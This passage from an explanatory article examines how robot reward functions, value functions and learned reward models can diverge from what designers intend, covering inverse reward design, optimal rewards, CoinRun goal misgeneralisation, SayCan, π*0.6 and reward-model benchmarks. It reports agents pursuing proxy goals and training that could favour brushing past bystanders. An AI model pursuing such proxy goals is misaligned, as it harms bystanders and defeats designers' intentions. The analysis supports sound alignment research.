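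A robot could allow for such mistakes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, given the situations the designer had in mind. Suppose the delivery robot's first building had no ramps, so its reward has no penalty for them. A robot that takes the reward literally will treat the ramp in its second building as harmless. A robot using inverse reward design would infer that a reward with a heavy penalty for ramps would have produced the same behaviour in the first building, so it can't tell which reward the designer meant. If it plans cautiously, it takes another route. The same caution may make it avoid a harmless new carpet. It also can't be cautious about a feature it doesn't represent, such as privacy.

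Booth and colleagues think their study supports this approach, because their experts wrote rewards that were better read as clues to the intended goal than as complete specifications of it.

### A reward that differs on purpose

A reward may also differ from the designer's utility function for a good reason. Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed in 2009 that designers should keep two functions apart. As in Wahde's method, a fitness function F scores an agent's whole history by the designer's standard. The reward function r is what the agent learns from. The best reward is the one that leads this particular agent to the highest fitness on average:

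r* = argmax E[F(h)], over the available reward functions r

Here *h* is the history the agent produces while learning from r, and the average covers all the environments the designer cares about. An agent with perfect knowledge and unlimited computing power could do no better than to maximise F itself, but a limited agent can sometimes score higher on F by maximising a different reward. Suppose the delivery robot plans only ten steps ahead and its charger is fifteen steps away. If it earns reward only for parcels, no plan it considers includes any benefit from charging, so it eventually runs out of power. An extra reward for moving towards the charger when the battery is low leads to more deliveries, although the owner cares only about parcels.

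Hungry Thirsty comes from this line of work. Booth and colleagues report that the reward in the last column was the best one Singh and his co-authors found for a version that never ends.

| State | Designer's measure | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |

The designer's measure gives the agent nothing for drinking. The best reward is slightly higher for a hungry agent once it has drunk, so the agent can learn that water is useful before it reaches the food. If sitting by the water earned more than eating, the agent would never leave, but the increase is small enough to avoid this. Because thirst comes by chance, a step of eating earns about 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.55 on average, far more than the −0.01 for sitting by the water.

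In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. Rewarded behaviour can serve fitness either directly, as eating does in their experiments, or only through several intermediate steps, as exploration does.

We therefore can't infer what the designer wants from the reward, even when the reward is excellent. Someone who saw only the last column might think the designer cared about thirst. This doesn't really conflict with Knox and colleagues' advice to reward outcomes instead of methods, since they accept hints as part of the training method if the designer states the true objective separately. But Booth and colleagues' experiments show that a reward chosen to compensate for one learner's weaknesses may not suit another, which limits how far a designer can reuse it.

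### When the reward is right and the learned value is wrong

A value function can be wrong even if the reward is perfect, for example because the robot has limited experience. Suppose ten routes to a desk are all worth 6, but the robot's estimate for each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The highest estimate is then almost certainly 7, so the robot takes that route expecting 7 and gets 6. Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates favours the ones that are too high. More trips usually shrink the error.

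More training under the same conditions doesn't help with goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it after training, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. When they varied the coin's position in a small share of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often.

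The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout, because the agent earned it only for getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward in every training level, so training couldn't distinguish them. The experiment used a small network and one game, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is in robots. The delivery robot could have the same problem if every recipient in its first office sat at a desk. It might then leave a parcel on an empty desk while the recipient waits on a sofa.

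To find out which step failed, an engineer can start with a check that Knox and colleagues recommend, comparing the reward for the trip on which the robot misbehaved with the reward for the same trip changed just enough to remove the fault. Suppose the robot cuts the corner by the kitchen and earns 8.5. If a wider turn would have earned 8.2, the reward encourages the fault. If the wider turn would have earned 8.9, the reward is not the cause, and the engineer should check which turn the value function gives a higher value. If it is the wider one, the fault lies in how the robot chooses its actions.

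Published results often don't show whether a car crashed because it had learned badly or because the reward made crashing worthwhile. Only three of the eight papers with reward shaping reported how much reward their trained cars earned, which readers need to know to tell these causes apart.

### Imitation, and a value that means feasibility

Many current robots learn mainly by imitation. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction, and training brings its movements closer to those of human demonstrators. Nobody has to assign a number to any outcome. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues object that RT-2, an early example from 2023, has no explicit representation of goals, which makes it hard to interpret or regulate. An observer could still describe such a model's behaviour with a utility function, but the function would include the demonstrators' habits. If the demonstrators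 always happened to pass a plant on the left, the robot would seem to value doing so.

In *ISEED*, Pasquali, Rea and colleagues (2026) take a stricter view of what counts as a value, which they think must grow out of the robot's own experience. They argue that a robot under artificial constraints may behave consistently with a value without having it. Their robot, a humanoid head that watches people, has a built-in weighting that counts a change in the number of faces more than a change in sound. It doesn't yet act on values it has learned, so their argument remains untested. Where a value came from matters less to the delivery robot's owner than whether it predicts what the robot will do in a new building.

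SayCan, a Google system from 2022, has a value function that rates whether each of the robot's skills is feasible in the present state, not whether anyone wants the result. Each skill had its own reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so its value is roughly the probability that it will succeed. A language model rates how relevant each skill is to the instruction, and the robot multiplies the two ratings. The figures below are invented for the instruction "take this parcel to the director".

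| Skill | Relevance | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the parcel | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Drive to the director's office | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Open the window | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Opening the window has the highest value although nobody asked for it, so someone who mistook the value function for the robot's goal would wrongly expect it to keep opening windows. The product of value and relevance resembles an expected utility, with value as the probability and relevance as the utility. But like the Coruña group's version, it assigns zero utility to every failed attempt, whether the failure breaks a cup or hurts a visitor.

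### A value function that predicts the time to success

The company Physical Intelligence gave the value function a larger role in π*0.6, a vision-language-action model it described in November 2025. The model first learns from demonstrations and then improves through its own attempts and people's corrections. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. A separate network learns from these labels to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failed attempts.

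The prediction shows which actions helped. Suppose the network expects 40 more steps, and ten steps later it expects 25. The robot has used ten steps and come fifteen closer, so its actions were five steps better than expected:

advantage = 40 − 25 − 10 = 5

Training then marks each action as better or worse than expected. The policy learns to associate actions with these marks, and when the robot is deployed, the engineers set it to produce actions marked as better. According to the company, this more than doubled the work done per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The tasks included making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes.

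This value function is closer to a goal than SayCan's because it helped shape the robot's behaviour. It represents the narrow goal of finishing soon without an outcome that someone labelled a failure. If nobody marks a delivery as failed when the robot brushes past a visitor, the robot receives no penalty, and training favours doing so if it saves time. The trained policy can also run without the value function, so an engineer who found that the function gave a sensible value for a new corridor would still have to check whether the policy acts sensibly there.

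### How well robot reward models judge

Several groups now build general reward models, which score how well a robot in a video carries out an instruction. With one, a designer doesn't have to write a reward for each task. *RoboReward* (2026) compared such models' scores with ratings out of 5. Its own model was off by 0.665 points on average, GPT-5 mini by 0.691 and GPT-5 by 0.811. Individual scores can be much further off than the average. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robots, gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that had collapsed beside a closed drawer and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened the drawer.

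*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, October 2026) presents the broadest test so far, with 2,792 recordings of two-armed robots from 15 simulated and 20 real tasks. The table gives results for models that had seen no demonstration of the task. One column shows results for Robometer, a robot reward model from March 2026. The last column shows the scores that random guessing without ties would get, calculated from how each test is scored.

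| Test | What a correct model does | Best score | Robometer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Scores a successful attempt above a failed one | 90 | 81 | 50 |
| Exact instruction | Credits the robot more under the true instruction than under any of four altered ones | 70 | 29 | 20 |
| Reversal | Raises its score as the video plays forwards and lowers it as the video plays backwards | 96 | 89 | 0 |
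| Repeated scenes | Raises its score as work accumulates, though the scene looks the same | 91 | 2 | 0 |
| Failure and recovery | Follows an error, any attempt to correct it and the outcome | 34 | 25 | 17 |

Even the best model, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6.1 Sol, misjudged about one in ten pairs of successful and failed attempts. The exact-instruction test is the most relevant to goals, because the video stays the same and only the request changes. Flora, a model trained to grade partial results and single steps, did best on this test but still failed three times in ten. It had the most trouble when the object named in the instruction changed. A robot trained on such judgements could receive the full reward for bringing the wrong parcel.

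Robo-Dopamine fails this test in a different way. Liu and colleagues gave it a demonstration of each task, and its newer versions ranked successes above failures about 87 percent of the time. But when they changed the instruction, its score usually stayed the same, and no version passed the full test more than about 3 percent of the time. The score seems to measure resemblance to the demonstration, regardless of the instruction.

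The reversal test exposes an error like the one in CoinRun. In a recording of a successful attempt, later frames nearly always show more progress, so a model can do well by treating later as better. A model that tracked only elapsed time would score 100 on an ordinary forward video and on the repeated scenes, and 0 on reversal. TOPReward-32B, which uses a language model's estimate of how likely it is that the task is complete, scored 94 on ordinary video, 91 on repeated scenes and 25 on reversal. If its forward half went as well as the ordinary video, its score while the video ran backwards had a correlation of about −0.4 with the correct direction, so it tended to keep rising while the robot's work was being undone. Its 91 was the best result on repeated scenes, but this is weak evidence of memory because a model can score well there by tracking elapsed time.

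The models were worst at scoring failure and recovery. Several raised their scores when a robot tried to correct an error, then didn't lower them when the attempt failed. Liu and colleagues warn that training a robot on such scores could reinforce ineffective corrections. For example, a delivery robot might learn to fumble with a dropped parcel instead of picking it up. The models also had trouble identifying when an error began. Flora was the most accurate of the models that weren't given a demonstration, but its estimates were off by an average of a quarter of the recording, or 15 seconds in a one-minute task.

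Results depend on what a test measures. *Robometer* (2026) reports that its model detected failed and incomplete attempts better than its rivals, with few false alarms. This is compatible with the score of 25 in the table, because judging a whole attempt is easier than following each stage of an error. The RoboReward models scored only 28 and 31 on success, which is worse than guessing, but they give whole-number ratings that often tie, and the test counts a tie as a miss. A model's strengths may also depend on the robot. GPT-6.1 Sol's score for repeated scenes fell from 90 to 78 on a robot with a different body.

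All these tests measure how far the robot has got with its task. The recordings in RoboValue cover smooth successes, errors, recoveries, repeated actions and different orders of work, but none of these categories compares progress with harm to a bystander. Knox and colleagues suggest that their checks could also help evaluate learned rewards. A designer could show a reward model one video where the delivery robot knocks someone over halfway to the desk, and another where it never leaves its dock. A model that measures only progress will score the first video higher, the same mistake as in seven of the nine driving rewards.
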